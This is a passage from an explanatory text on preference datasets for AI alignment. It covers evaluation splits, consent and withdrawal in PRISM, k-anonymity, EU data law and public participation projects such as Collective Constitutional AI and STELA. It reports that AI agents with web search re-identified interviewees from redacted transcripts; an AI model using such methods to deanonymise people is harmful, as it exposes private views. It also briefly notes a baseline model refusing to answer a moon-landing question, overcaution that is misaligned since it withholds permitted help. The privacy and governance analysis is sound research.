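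The data a developer holds back for testing should match the claim being made. Wu and Bodhwani note that holding back new questions, new groups, new combinations of traits or later periods tests a different ability in each case. *PRISM-X*, for example, tested the same people at a later period, so its results are better evidence of whether preferences last than of whether they transfer to other people.

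Repeating the analysis on a second dataset helps reveal which results depend on one team's choices. PRISM and Community Alignment are useful for this because they differ in language, date, recruitment and how models generated the answers, but those differences also make a failure harder to interpret. If a method works on PRISM but not on Community Alignment, the cause could be the participants or the fact that Meta's prepared prompts avoid politics and health. Restricting both datasets to English and to similar topics would narrow down the possible causes.

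Finally, anyone who reports results for subgroups should give the number of people in each one and a margin of error. The number of judgements can't replace these figures, because thousands of scores can come from a few dozen people. Overall accuracy can't replace them either. Wu and Bodhwani give an example that also fits the message about grief. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer a secular reply, and a model predicts the reverse, it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group, but its overall prediction of 50% is exactly right.

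## Consent, privacy and withdrawal

PRISM's detailed profiles make its participants easier to identify, so it matters what they agreed to. Kirk and colleagues published their consent form and terms of use in full, which also makes PRISM a useful case to follow from start to finish. A University of Oxford ethics committee cleared the study, so any gaps in the form are probably common in other studies too.

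### What PRISM's participants agreed to

Participants read the consent form and ticked a box before they started the survey. The team explained that it wanted to understand people's preferences about AI language models. It said it would use the data for research, share them with other researchers and release them publicly in pseudonymised form.

Pseudonymised data replaces names with codes, but participants may still be identifiable. The team promised not to disclose anyone's identity and said it was not collecting contact details or IP addresses. It said that demographic details and short written survey answers could identify participants.

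That list leaves out the conversations, which are probably the most revealing part of the dataset. In their data statement, Kirk and colleagues call them "highly personal" and mention abortion, religion, immigration, workplace disputes and intimate relationships. The team told participants that the risks were equivalent to those of using ChatGPT. This is fair for the risk of reading something false or offensive, which that passage was mainly about, but ChatGPT users don't expect their conversations to be published next to their age and religion.

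### Whether consent to research covers AI development

PRISM's terms of use are broader than its consent form. People who download the dataset may develop AI systems with it as well as study it. The human-written text has a CC-BY-4.0 licence, so anyone may reuse it, even commercially, if they credit the source. The consent form contains nothing about developing AI, commercial use or licences.

The models' answers in PRISM have a non-commercial licence. This limits companies, because training a reward model on PRISM's scores requires the answers that participants scored. A company could still take the prompts, have its own model write new answers and train a product on those.

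The consent can reasonably be read as covering such uses. Participants knew that the release would be public and that the study was about how AI models behave, so better models are an obvious result. Research on models is also hard to separate from their development. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained models on PRISM's prompts to answer a scientific question. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, supports a broad reading. The European Data Protection Board, a body of EU privacy regulators, quotes a GDPR passage that counts technological development and privately funded work as research in its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026).

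However, participants agreed to share their data with "other researchers", and many would have taken that to mean academics. Some people would gladly help a university but not a technology company for the same money. Even if participants would probably have accepted a particular use of their data, that does not mean they agreed to it.

The consent seems to cover experiments on training methods, including those that company researchers run and publish. It is much less clear that it covers building a commercial chatbot. A sentence about this use on the consent form would have settled the matter, though it might have discouraged some people from taking part.

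### Withdrawing from a public dataset

PRISM's participants could withdraw their data by emailing the team within 14 days of submitting it. For the last participants, this window closed in early January 2024, before the dataset's release. The team could have accepted withdrawals until the release, since no outsider had a copy before then, but it would have had to redo some of its analysis.

The terms of use let anyone in the dataset ask for their entries to be removed, with no stated deadline, and the team promises to do so within 30 days of verifying their identity. But participants who read only the consent form would think they could no longer withdraw after two weeks. Kirk and colleagues also commit to making no further updates to the dataset, presumably except for removals.

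To verify a request, the team needs a way to connect a person to a code. It evidently still had one in 2025, when it showed returning participants their old instructions. Destroying that link would protect participants if someone broke into the team's files, but it would make late withdrawal very difficult.

Removing entries from the two websites that host PRISM only affects future downloads. The team can't delete copies from other people's computers. Under the GDPR, an organisation that has published personal data and must erase them also has to take reasonable steps to inform others who are using them. Those steps may achieve little for PRISM, because the download is open and the team has no full list of people to contact.

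Removing a person's data from a trained model is even harder. Each of their choices slightly changes a huge number of parameters, and other people's choices change the same parameters, so a developer can't simply find and delete one person's contribution. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without that person's data, which is expensive.

The effect that remains is usually small, however, because participants who talked to models scored an average of only 49 answers each, out of 68,371. For most people who withdraw, the downloaded copies are probably the bigger worry, because they contain the person's own words. Researchers can remove part of a person's effect from a personalised model. In the follow-up study, they could delete a participant's learned code, although that person's choices would still have influenced the rest of the model.

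### How someone could identify a participant

Before releasing PRISM, Kirk and colleagues used software to search it for phone numbers and email addresses, then read the 167 human-written texts it flagged. None contained personal information. This is weak evidence about the other texts, because the software did not search for other identifying details, such as the name of an employer or a village.

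The team classed eight PRISM participants as Indigenous. PRISM has six age bands, so age and two genders make 12 combinations. If eight people fell into these at random, four or five would be the only person in their combination, and country of birth would separate most of the others. The dataset also includes participants' own descriptions of their ethnicity, which can be more specific than the team's categories.

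Being unique in a dataset is not the same as being identified. Suppose one record belongs to an Indigenous woman aged 45 to 54 who was born in Canada. Thousands of people fit that description. But suppose she also asks a chatbot about a dispute at the clinic where she works and names the small town it is in. A stranger might now find her with a few searches, and could then read her views on religion and abortion. A colleague who knew that she had taken part wouldn't even need the name of the town. (This woman is imaginary, but the combination of data is the one that PRISM contains.)

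With AI agents, such searches now take little effort. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tested them on interview transcripts that Anthropic had released in December 2025 after redacting some details. An AI interviewer had asked 1,250 professionals about their use of AI. Li examined the 125 interviews with scientists. A language model picked out 24 that mentioned published work, and an agent with web search then looked for the publications.

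The agent produced high-confidence matches for seven interviews, and Li confirmed six of them by hand. Some of the matched works were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. The scientists had discussed potentially embarrassing matters, such as doubts about their own technical skills and criticism of colleagues.

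*AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and reports 43 verified matches (3.4%). The true identities are not public, so verification can't show how many of these matches are correct. To measure accuracy, the researchers built 822 synthetic interviews based on public information about known people.

These rates don't transfer directly to PRISM, because a published paper is easy to search for and an opinion about immigration usually isn't. But PRISM attaches a detailed profile to every conversation. Li also points out that the risk can grow after release, as models improve and more information appears online. Kirk and colleagues can't take back PRISM, which they released before agents like Li's were widely available.

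### k-anonymity and the cost of hiding details

K-anonymity is a common measure of this kind of exposure. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of identifying traits in it belongs to at least k people. The table shows six imaginary participants before and after a researcher merges their ages and countries of birth into broader categories.

| Participant | Age | Country of birth | Merged age | Merged region | Preferred reply to a grieving user |
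|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | Kenya | 18–34 | Africa | Religious |
| 2 | 27 | Ghana | 18–34 | Africa | Religious |
| 3 | 31 | Nigeria | 18–34 | Africa | Religious |
| 4 | 47 | Norway | 45–64 | Europe | Secular |
| 5 | 52 | Spain | 45–64 | Europe | Religious |
| 6 | 60 | Poland | 45–64 | Europe | Secular |

With exact ages and countries, everyone is unique, so k is 1. Once ages and countries are merged into broader groups, three people share each combination, so k is 3. Someone who knows that a 23-year-old Kenyan took part can no longer tell which record is the Kenyan's, but can still infer their preference because all three young Africans preferred the religious reply. A high k doesn't prevent this when everyone in a group gave the same answer.

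Merging also removes information. Nobody can use the merged data to compare Kenyans with Ghanaians, or to notice that a result depends on the only Spaniard. Homan and colleagues lost information in a similar way when they protected seven people's anonymity by putting them in an "Other" group that meant very little.

PRISM has a k of 1 on country of birth alone, because 23 countries supplied one person each. To raise k to 5, the team would have had to merge or hide 37 countries, about half the total. Only 63 of the 1,500 participants were born in those countries, and a researcher can't estimate a country's preferences from four people or fewer. Releasing only the region for these 63 people would therefore have had little effect on statistical analysis. It would have been a greater loss for anyone who reads individual answers to look for overlooked objections, since a person's background often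 helps to explain their objection.

Free text is a bigger obstacle to anonymity. k-anonymity works for traits people can share, such as an age band, but practically every conversation is unique. PRISM could have five people in every demographic combination and still contain a conversation that identifies one of them. Researchers can remove the text, separate it from the profiles or restrict who sees it, but each makes the data less useful or harder to get.

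### Broad, tiered and dynamic consent

Researchers can also choose how to ask for consent. The table shows how three kinds of consent might work for a dataset like PRISM.

| Type | What participants agree to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | An area of research, before anyone knows the exact projects | One box for research on how people use AI |
| Tiered | Some uses but not others | Separate boxes for publishing scores, publishing conversations and training commercial models |
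| Dynamic | Individual projects as they arise, with the option to revise earlier choices | A message about each proposed new use |

PRISM's consent form is closest to broad consent. This suits a public dataset, since nobody can list all its future uses, but participants have to accept a lot of uncertainty. The EDPB accepts broad consent for research if researchers follow ethical standards and add safeguards to make up for the vague purpose.

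Dynamic consent gives participants the most control, but it is hard to combine with a dataset that anyone can download. The researchers would have to stay in contact with participants for years, know about every new project and be able to stop the ones that participants reject. Dynamic consent could work for a dataset that stays on the team's own servers. In either case, many participants would stop answering messages, and the team would need to decide in advance how to treat those who don't reply.

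Tiered consent seems best for most preference datasets. A participant could, for example, let researchers publish their scores but keep their conversations private. But people who refuse may differ from people who agree. If half the Indigenous participants withheld their conversations and hardly anyone else did, the public dataset would be less diverse than the sample. The builder should report how many people in each group refused, if the groups are large enough to do so safely.

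### Anthropic Interviewer before and after March 2026

Anthropic's rules have moved towards giving participants a choice. When Li reported the six matches, the company replied that participants had consented to the release of raw transcripts. It had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified the dataset's description but left the data online.

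Li accepts that participants consented but doubts that they understood the risk. The interviewer reassured people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, which a participant could easily take as a promise of anonymity. Telling people to leave out identifying details is also of limited help if the interviewer then asks scientists to describe a recent project from first idea to final output.

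Anthropic has since used the same tool to interview users of Claude, under different rules. For sessions in December 2025, Anthropic says it will use the responses to do research, improve its models and services, and publish its results. Only staff who need the responses can see them, and the company stores them for up to five years. In its explanation of these rules, Anthropic doesn't mention letting participants choose during the session whether to share their responses.

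For sessions on or after 23 March 2026, Anthropic may publish a person's de-identified responses and share data with selected outsiders, such as researchers and journalists. It says it will do so in line with the choices people make during the session, "where applicable". It may also analyse one person's responses to several studies together, and combine responses with aggregated data on how people use Claude.

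Participants who are offered a choice now have more control over sharing. But the range of possible uses has also grown, and the phrase "where applicable" leaves it unclear when people get to choose. Outsiders may also receive more than the interview, because the company's definition of "Study Participation Data" covers associated account data. A choice during the session is a simple form of tiered consent, but it protects people only if they understand that they may still be identifiable after their names are removed.

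### What EU law requires

At least 240 of PRISM's participants lived in the EU, and the University of Oxford is subject to the UK's separate version of the GDPR. Under the EU's version, organisations need a legal basis to use any personal data, and they may not use data that reveal ethnic origin, religious beliefs or political opinions unless an exception applies. PRISM's survey asked about ethnicity and religion, and many of the conversations reveal political opinions.

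The EDPB describes several exceptions that researchers can use. EU or national law may authorise the research, with specific measures to protect people. Otherwise, researchers can ask for explicit consent, which may be broad or dynamic. They can sometimes use data that people have clearly made public themselves, for example on social media. This exception probably doesn't fit PRISM, because the researchers published the data rather than the participants.

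Consent to take part in a study can be separate from the legal basis for using a participant's data. Ethics committees usually require consent, but a university's legal basis for using the data may be its public task, and a company may be able to rely on its legitimate interests.

The GDPR also gives scientific research some freedoms:

- Researchers may reuse data that someone collected for another purpose without testing whether the purposes are compatible.
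- They may store data for longer.
- They may refuse to erase data if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

Researchers still need a legal basis and safeguards, and should use anonymous or pseudonymised data whenever it is good enough for their purpose. The threshold for refusing to erase someone's data is high. Removing one of PRISM's 1,500 participants would hardly ruin a study, so Kirk and colleagues' promise to honour removal requests looks right both legally and ethically.

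It is uncertain whether a company that trains a chatbot on PRISM is doing research. The EDPB's draft guidelines, published for consultation in April 2026, list six factors for deciding, and an organisation that doesn't meet all of them has to justify its claim to be doing research. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that a drug company's clinical trial can qualify, while a retailer's analysis of its sales to plan its marketing doesn't. Training a commercial chatbot falls somewhere between the two, and publishing the method would presumably help it qualify.

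In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to EU rules called the Digital Omnibus. It would define scientific research to include technological development and allow a commercial aim. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) reports that some members of the European Parliament want to confirm that developing and testing AI can be research, while others want to exclude it. The outcome could decide whether many companies can use the research freedoms for preference data.

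The Commission also proposed that data would not always count as personal even if they could be used to identify someone. A company that downloaded PRISM might then have argued that the data were not personal in its hands. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, rejected this proposal in its negotiating position, which it announced on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council does want to allow the use of sensitive data in AI training, with new safeguards.

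None of these amendments was in force by early December 2026. Parliament had to agree its own position before final talks could start, and on 27 November Science Europe's *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* still referred to "upcoming negotiations".

### Whether paid participants can refuse

Consent means little if people aren't free to refuse. PRISM's participants were not employees of the university and could choose other studies on Prolific, so refusing was easier for them than it would be for workers whose manager asked them to take part. They could also answer "prefer not to say" to demographic questions. Only one person did so for age and nine for education.

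Leaving during the conversations meant losing more money, because participants would be paid for the survey but not for any conversations they had finished. The whole task paid about £10.50 on average, which matters more to some people than to others. People could apparently leave between the stages, since 104 completed only the survey, although technical problems may have stopped some of them.

The timing of consent seems a bigger problem than the amount paid. Participants agreed to publication before they wrote anything. They then had conversations about their values and controversial subjects, and may have revealed more than they planned. A better procedure would show people their conversations at the end, let them delete passages or refuse publication, and pay them the same whatever they decided. The builder would lose some data but could be more confident that the remaining participants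 meant to share theirs.

### When one person's consent affects others

Participants can only consent for themselves, but their data often concern other people. A conversation about a workplace dispute may identify a colleague, and one about a marriage usually identifies a spouse. Neither has agreed to be included or is likely to know the dataset exists. Builders can reduce this risk by asking participants not to describe identifiable people and by checking for such descriptions before release.

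An Indigenous participant could reveal a ceremony that their community keeps private. Replacing the participant's name with a code would not protect the community. Data protection law also offers little help, because it mostly gives rights to individuals. Some communities therefore want control over data about them as a group.

People should not need their community's permission for everything they say. A woman who wants to ask a chatbot about leaving her religion, for example, should not need approval from its leaders, who may not speak for most members. It seems reasonable to let individuals share their own opinions and experiences, but to consult the community before publishing knowledge that belongs to it collectively.

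Agreeing to share their own views also doesn't make someone a representative of their group. PRISM's eight Indigenous participants agreed to describe their own preferences, and they may belong to several different peoples. A developer who trains a model to answer Indigenous users based on those eight people's preferences would be treating their consent as permission to speak for millions of people who were never asked.

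## Giving participants a say in decisions

Consent lets people refuse to take part in a dataset, but it doesn't give them control over how researchers build it or what companies do with it. For example, someone who picks a religious reply to a grieving user has given a judgement. They would share control if they could also help decide whether the dataset should cover grief, how to combine their choice with other people's, or what a developer must do with the result.

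Kirk and colleagues call PRISM participatory, and its participants had unusual freedom to choose their own topics, describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, and write instructions for an ideal AI. But their participation was limited, because they had no way to make developers change model answers they disliked.

### Work, consultation and justice

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, distinguish three forms of participation:

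- participation as work, in which people produce or improve the data that a system needs
- participation as consultation, in which designers ask people for their views during short projects
- participation as justice, in which designers and the people affected form long-term partnerships based on trust and mutual benefit

Participation as work includes people who don't realise they are taking part, such as Google Maps users whose movements help predict traffic. Sloane and colleagues complain that much of this work happens without consent, acknowledgement or pay. PRISM's participants consented and were paid, but their contribution was still mostly work.

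Sloane and colleagues also warn against participation-washing, which means presenting people as having had a say in decisions when they had none. They compare machine learning with other fields where this has happened. In international development, for example, agencies have used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes. Some cities require public workshops before approving a building project, but the experts who run the workshops may ignore what residents say.

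A company that hires people to compare answers is participation-washing if it describes the work as democratic control, but not if it describes it as a job.

*Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) relates the three forms to Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation", which ranks ways of involving citizens by how much power each gives them. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) recommend asking who mainly benefits. For most preference datasets, the developer gets a better model and pays the participants a wage, which may be a fair exchange but doesn't give them more power.

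Sloane and colleagues doubt that a company can achieve participation as justice, because its products have to expand cheaply into new markets, while partnerships take constant work. If they are right, almost every corporate project will fail their highest standard, so comparing projects by which decisions they share with participants is more informative.

### Decisions that participants could share

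The table lists six decisions, using replies to grieving users as the example.

| Decision | What participants could help decide |
|---|---|
| Questions | Whether the dataset should cover grief, and in which situations |
| Categories | Whether to treat religious people as one group or several |
| Recruitment | Whose views are missing, and how to reach those people |
| Aggregation | Whether to follow the majority or protect the worst-off group |
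| Permitted uses | Whether a company may train a commercial chatbot on the data |
| What happens afterwards | Whether the developer must adopt the result or explain why not |

Builders can share some of these decisions with participants and keep the rest. *LIVS* (2025) describes a preference dataset for AI-generated images of public spaces in Montreal. The dataset's builders shared the choice of categories with community organisations, contacting 100 and treating those that joined as co-researchers. In three workshops that began in 2023, participants discussed what fair design would mean for local public spaces. The process produced 634 initial concepts about matters such as accessibility and safety. For most preference datasets, researchers would have written such a list themselves.

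The last decision in the table limits the value of the others, because participants might choose every question and category and still change nothing if the developer can ignore the answers.

### How OpenAI turned answers into proposals

OpenAI's 2025 project went further than most, because the company used participants' input to revise the Model Spec, its rules for how models should behave. The roughly 1,000 participants ranked answers to prompts and explained their choices, but they didn't read the Spec.

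OpenAI then gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same answers. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, a random ranking would have agreed with participants about half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training included data related to human preferences. The ranker might therefore agree with participants on points that the Spec doesn't settle. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much of the agreement comes from the Spec.

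OpenAI used two methods to look for possible changes to the Spec where the ranker and participants disagreed most. In the automated method, a reasoning model analyzed the rankings and written reasons, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that made the ranker agree more with participants. In the human-led method, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' reasons supported each change, contradicted it or didn't address it.

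The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read everything if there are many more participants.

Automation may also make minorities easier to overlook. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research by Zhu and colleagues, who found that summaries written by language models systematically under-represent minority views and depend on the order of the contributions. OpenAI's system wrote rules instead of summaries, but it also had to condense many people's reasons into a few sentences. OpenAI gave the model conversations both in large batches and one at a time, and the resulting proposals overlapped substantially. This somewhat eases the concern about order but not the concern about minorities, because OpenAI was looking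 for preferences that the crowd shared.

Staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks the data couldn't reveal. They also considered whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. The research team revised the proposals during these discussions.

OpenAI didn't ask participants to approve the final proposals, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. Asking them would have been feasible, since 685 of the original participants later took part in the follow-up test for CoVal, the dataset of participants' criteria. OpenAI could have shown them the old and new wording and asked whether the change reflected their views.

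### What OpenAI adopted and set aside

One adopted change clarified the rule on political content. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the announcement, the old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, politician or party.

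OpenAI (2025) included the new wording in its Model Spec of 27 October, with examples. The model should write a persuasive speech in favour of a candidate if a user asks for one. But if the user wants a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, the model should decline and offer a letter that isn't aimed at him personally.

OpenAI set aside two popular requests. Many participants wanted models to produce more tailored political content, but OpenAI decided the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale was too great. A large share also wanted to allow erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this fitted its existing intentions but needed more research and product work to deploy responsibly. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account. The October Spec still barred tailored political persuasion and allowed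 erotica only in limited circumstances.

Both reasons are plausible. A participant who judges a single political letter can't see what would happen if a campaign sent a million of them, each written for its recipient. But the adopted change clarified an existing rule, while both rejected requests would have loosened the company's limits. OpenAI had warned that it would be less likely to adopt changes to rules with more authority, so people could influence the wording more easily than the principles.

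The project was a consultation, and OpenAI's candour about the project's limits is a good defence against the charge of participation-washing. But the company chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and approved the changes, which makes it harder to defend the announcement's opening claim that no one person or organisation should decide for everybody how AI behaves.

OpenAI still lets people outside the company influence its Model Spec but gives them no part in approving it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose changes and that staff from several departments approve the final text. The public can read and criticise the Spec, and OpenAI reports making many changes in response.

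### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public write the principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 US adults contributed to this constitution. The sample was representative of US adults on age, gender, income and geography, but the researchers couldn't match it on race because the survey company's tools didn't track race.

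Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Each person had to cast at least 30 votes, or vote on everything available, before adding a statement. Together they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34 per person, which seems to be the average per statement.)

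The researchers still influenced the agenda. They supplied 21 opening statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution, to show participants what a useful contribution looked like. Moderation left 275 statements. Most of the reasons for removal were uncontroversial, such as duplication, nonsense and hateful language. But the researchers also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but an AI agent that can send emails could report illegal activity, and nobody knows how the other participants would have voted on the statement.

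To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used software to sort participants into groups with similar voting patterns. It found two, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to more than 1,002, which the paper doesn't explain.) Each statement then received a score for "group-aware consensus":

score = share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller group agree with a statement. About 79% of all participants agree, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.475. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution.

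*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, since the larger group couldn't impose a statement that the smaller one disliked. However, the formula protects only the groups that the software finds. If a minority made up 10% of each group, and all its members rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the statement would still score 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and easily pass.

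The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe behaviour to encourage instead of behaviour to avoid.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. It did slightly worse on harmlessness, where people would be expected to prefer the other model about 53% of the time, a barely significant difference. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution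 explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer.

This is good evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that participants got what they voted for, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely a model followed its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Nearly everyone might agree that a chatbot should be respectful, but disagree about whether mentioning faith to a grieving stranger is respectful. OpenAI's participants judged specific answers, which makes such disagreements easier to see.

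### STELA's focus groups

Polis users vote on each other's statements but don't talk to each other. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) instead organised discussions among people from historically marginalised groups in the United States. They recruited 44 people who identified as women, Latino, African American or Southeast Asian. Each joined one of eight 90-minute online focus groups, two for each community, and received $150 for the session and a survey beforehand.

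The groups discussed short conversations between a user and a chatbot. In one, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that after five years in industry, the engineer is no longer underprivileged. A participant worried that such an answer could discourage someone from applying to university. Another comment was that the chatbot should have admitted it couldn't judge eligibility and referred the user to somebody who could. Clicking "inappropriate" would have recorded the objection but not this suggestion.

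Experts on harmful speech suggested the themes, and the researchers selected the conversations. Participants had some control over the agenda because the first group from each community could name missing themes. The researchers used these themes when preparing the second group's conversations. After the sessions, two researchers turned participants' comments into 38 rules. Outside experts checked the rules against participants' statements, but participants didn't formally approve the list.

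Bergman and colleagues compared these rules with those that developers had published for Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2. They sorted all the rules into categories and allowed a rule to count more than once. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the STELA entries, compared with 0–4% of the developers' entries. Avoiding harm accounted for 11% of the STELA entries and 31–73% of the developers' entries.

Part of the difference in harm probably arose because the researchers left obviously toxic conversations out of the examples, which gave participants less reason to propose rules against insults and threats. The emphasis on impartiality is more convincing, because Collective Constitutional AI found it too, with different participants and a different method. Both projects took place in the United States, however, and people elsewhere might have other priorities.

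### Meta's forum, dialogue and advisory group

Meta has tried several forms of consultation. In October 2023, it held a Community Forum on generative AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The 1,545 participants came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They answered a survey, discussed the issues in small groups, questioned experts and then took the survey again. This method can show how people's opinions change once they know more, but the organisers choose the subject and Meta decides what to do with the results.

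For the Community Alignment project, Meta used a platform called Remesh. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) explains that a Remesh moderator sends a question to a whole group, and participants write answers and then vote on one another's. The moderator can use the results to choose what to ask next.

Meta's exercise was the pilot for its survey of 15,000 people. Participants evaluated answers to ten prompts and wrote their preferred answers to four more. Their responses helped Zhang and colleagues decide which values to focus on in the survey, although the researchers classified the participants' answers and drew the conclusions.

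The project also had an external advisory group, whose members reviewed its plans and commented on its design and implementation. Zhang and colleagues thank them in the acknowledgements, but don't explain there how Meta chose them or which decisions they changed. Advice at the planning stage can be more useful than complaints after release, but without a record of the advice, outsiders can't tell how much influence the group had.

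Other organisations have experimented more widely. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (Ganguly and Moats, 2024) summarises ten projects from OpenAI's earlier Democratic Inputs to AI programme. One tested AI-assisted discussions in small video calls, and another combined online focus groups moderated by AI with in-person ones moderated by people. A third, Ubuntu-AI, developed a way for creators to benefit when their work is used in training.

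| Project | People | Who sets the agenda | Whether people discuss | Who must follow the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 project | About 1,000 | OpenAI | No | Nobody; OpenAI reviews proposals |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 | Participants, after opening statements and moderation | Only by voting on each other's statements | The researchers, for one experimental model |
| STELA | 44 | Experts and researchers, with additions from participants | Yes | Nobody |
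| Meta's 2023 forum | 1,545 | The organisers | Yes | Nobody |
| Community Alignment's Remesh exercise | About 1,000 | Researchers, with answers written by participants | Only by voting on each other's answers | Nobody; it informed a survey |

Participants wrote criteria for CoVal, which OpenAI released in 2026, but no developer had to use them. None of these projects let participants make a binding decision about a product the public uses.

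### Objections to sharing decisions

Participants may not know enough about AI to make good decisions. OpenAI's participants, for instance, judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or the risk that users would become emotionally dependent. Huang and colleagues excluded people who had no familiarity with generative AI after pilots produced unreliable data. This probably improved the statements, but it also excluded people who don't use AI but might be affected by it.

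It is better to inform people before asking for their views. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) outlines a discussion of how AI assistants should handle medical advice. Participants learn about the technology and the issue, hear each other's experiences, and weigh the trade-offs before they suggest policies. Whoever writes the briefing gains influence over the outcome, so people with opposing views should check it first. Developers have gaps in their knowledge too. Someone who lost a scholarship because of a wrong assumption may know more about that harm than the engineer who trained the chatbot.

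It is also unclear whom participants in small groups represent. A community organisation that joins a workshop may speak for only a few of the people it claims to serve, and a company may pick advisers who are unlikely to cause trouble. Publishing the selection rules and choosing some members by lot would help. Meta already had a suitable tool for selecting members, an algorithm designed for citizens' assemblies. Zhang and colleagues used it to select Community Alignment's balanced subsets, but this determined whose data to include rather than who should make decisions. Community organisations would still be valuable for their local knowledge, without having to act as elected representatives.

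Participation takes time and money. STELA paid its 44 participants only $6,600 in total, but it also needed experts, a professional moderator and researchers to analyse the discussions. The sessions ran from December 2022 to March 2023, a long delay for a company that releases several models a year. Sloane and colleagues accept that serious partnerships are expensive and want developers to budget for them. Developers could reduce the delay by keeping a standing panel and consulting it only on lasting decisions, such as the permitted uses of a dataset or the main rules for a model.

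The hardest objection to answer is that participation may change very little, because companies review the results and make the final decision. Companies have good reasons to keep some control, though. They are legally responsible for their products, and a majority of participants could support something dangerous. A thousand paid participants also have no mandate from the millions of people who use a chatbot.

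These reasons support a veto on safety and legal grounds, but not unlimited discretion. A company could publish the proposals before reviewing them, explain every rejection and ask participants to check the final wording. It could also promise to accept the result on questions where all the options are safe. One such question might be whether a chatbot should mention faith to a grieving user who hasn't brought it up. The promise would matter most if participants chose a default that the company's staff disliked.

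## Licences, access and long-term care of shared datasets

After a preference dataset is published, someone still has to decide who may use it, for what purposes, and whether participants should share in any profit. Someone also has to correct mistakes and pay for upkeep.

### Frozen and living datasets

Kirk and colleagues promise not to update PRISM, so a researcher who downloads it today gets the same data as one who downloaded it in 2024, apart from any removals. If the two researchers' results differ, they can largely rule out the data as the cause. However, PRISM will never include judgements of models released after 2023.

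A frozen dataset also keeps its mistakes. Some are easy to fix without changing the data, such as the tenfold error in PRISM's documentation about how many texts a filter flagged as harmful. But if the scores were wrong, the team would have to break its promise not to change the data or leave every new user to find the error. Numbered versions are a better policy, because a team can publish a corrected version with a list of changes and keep the old one so that others can still reproduce earlier results. Only removals at a participant's request would have to apply to every version.

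A living dataset takes new contributions after its first release. In *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) object that most open collections of conversations with AI are static, although preferences differ between people and change over time. They built a browser extension that records volunteers' conversations with ChatGPT and many open models. Each conversation stays on the volunteer's computer for 24 hours so that the volunteer can rate it with a thumbs up or down, or delete it. The extension then uploads it under a random code. Software removes names and addresses, and the team checks each new release by hand.

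The ShareLM collection contains over 2.3 million conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that the ShareLM extension doesn't yet have many users, and the total includes large older datasets such as PRISM. Someone who gets their entries removed from PRISM therefore also depends on ShareLM's team, and anyone else who has republished the data, to remove them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues take no responsibility for datasets that others collected, and ask users to check each one's licence.

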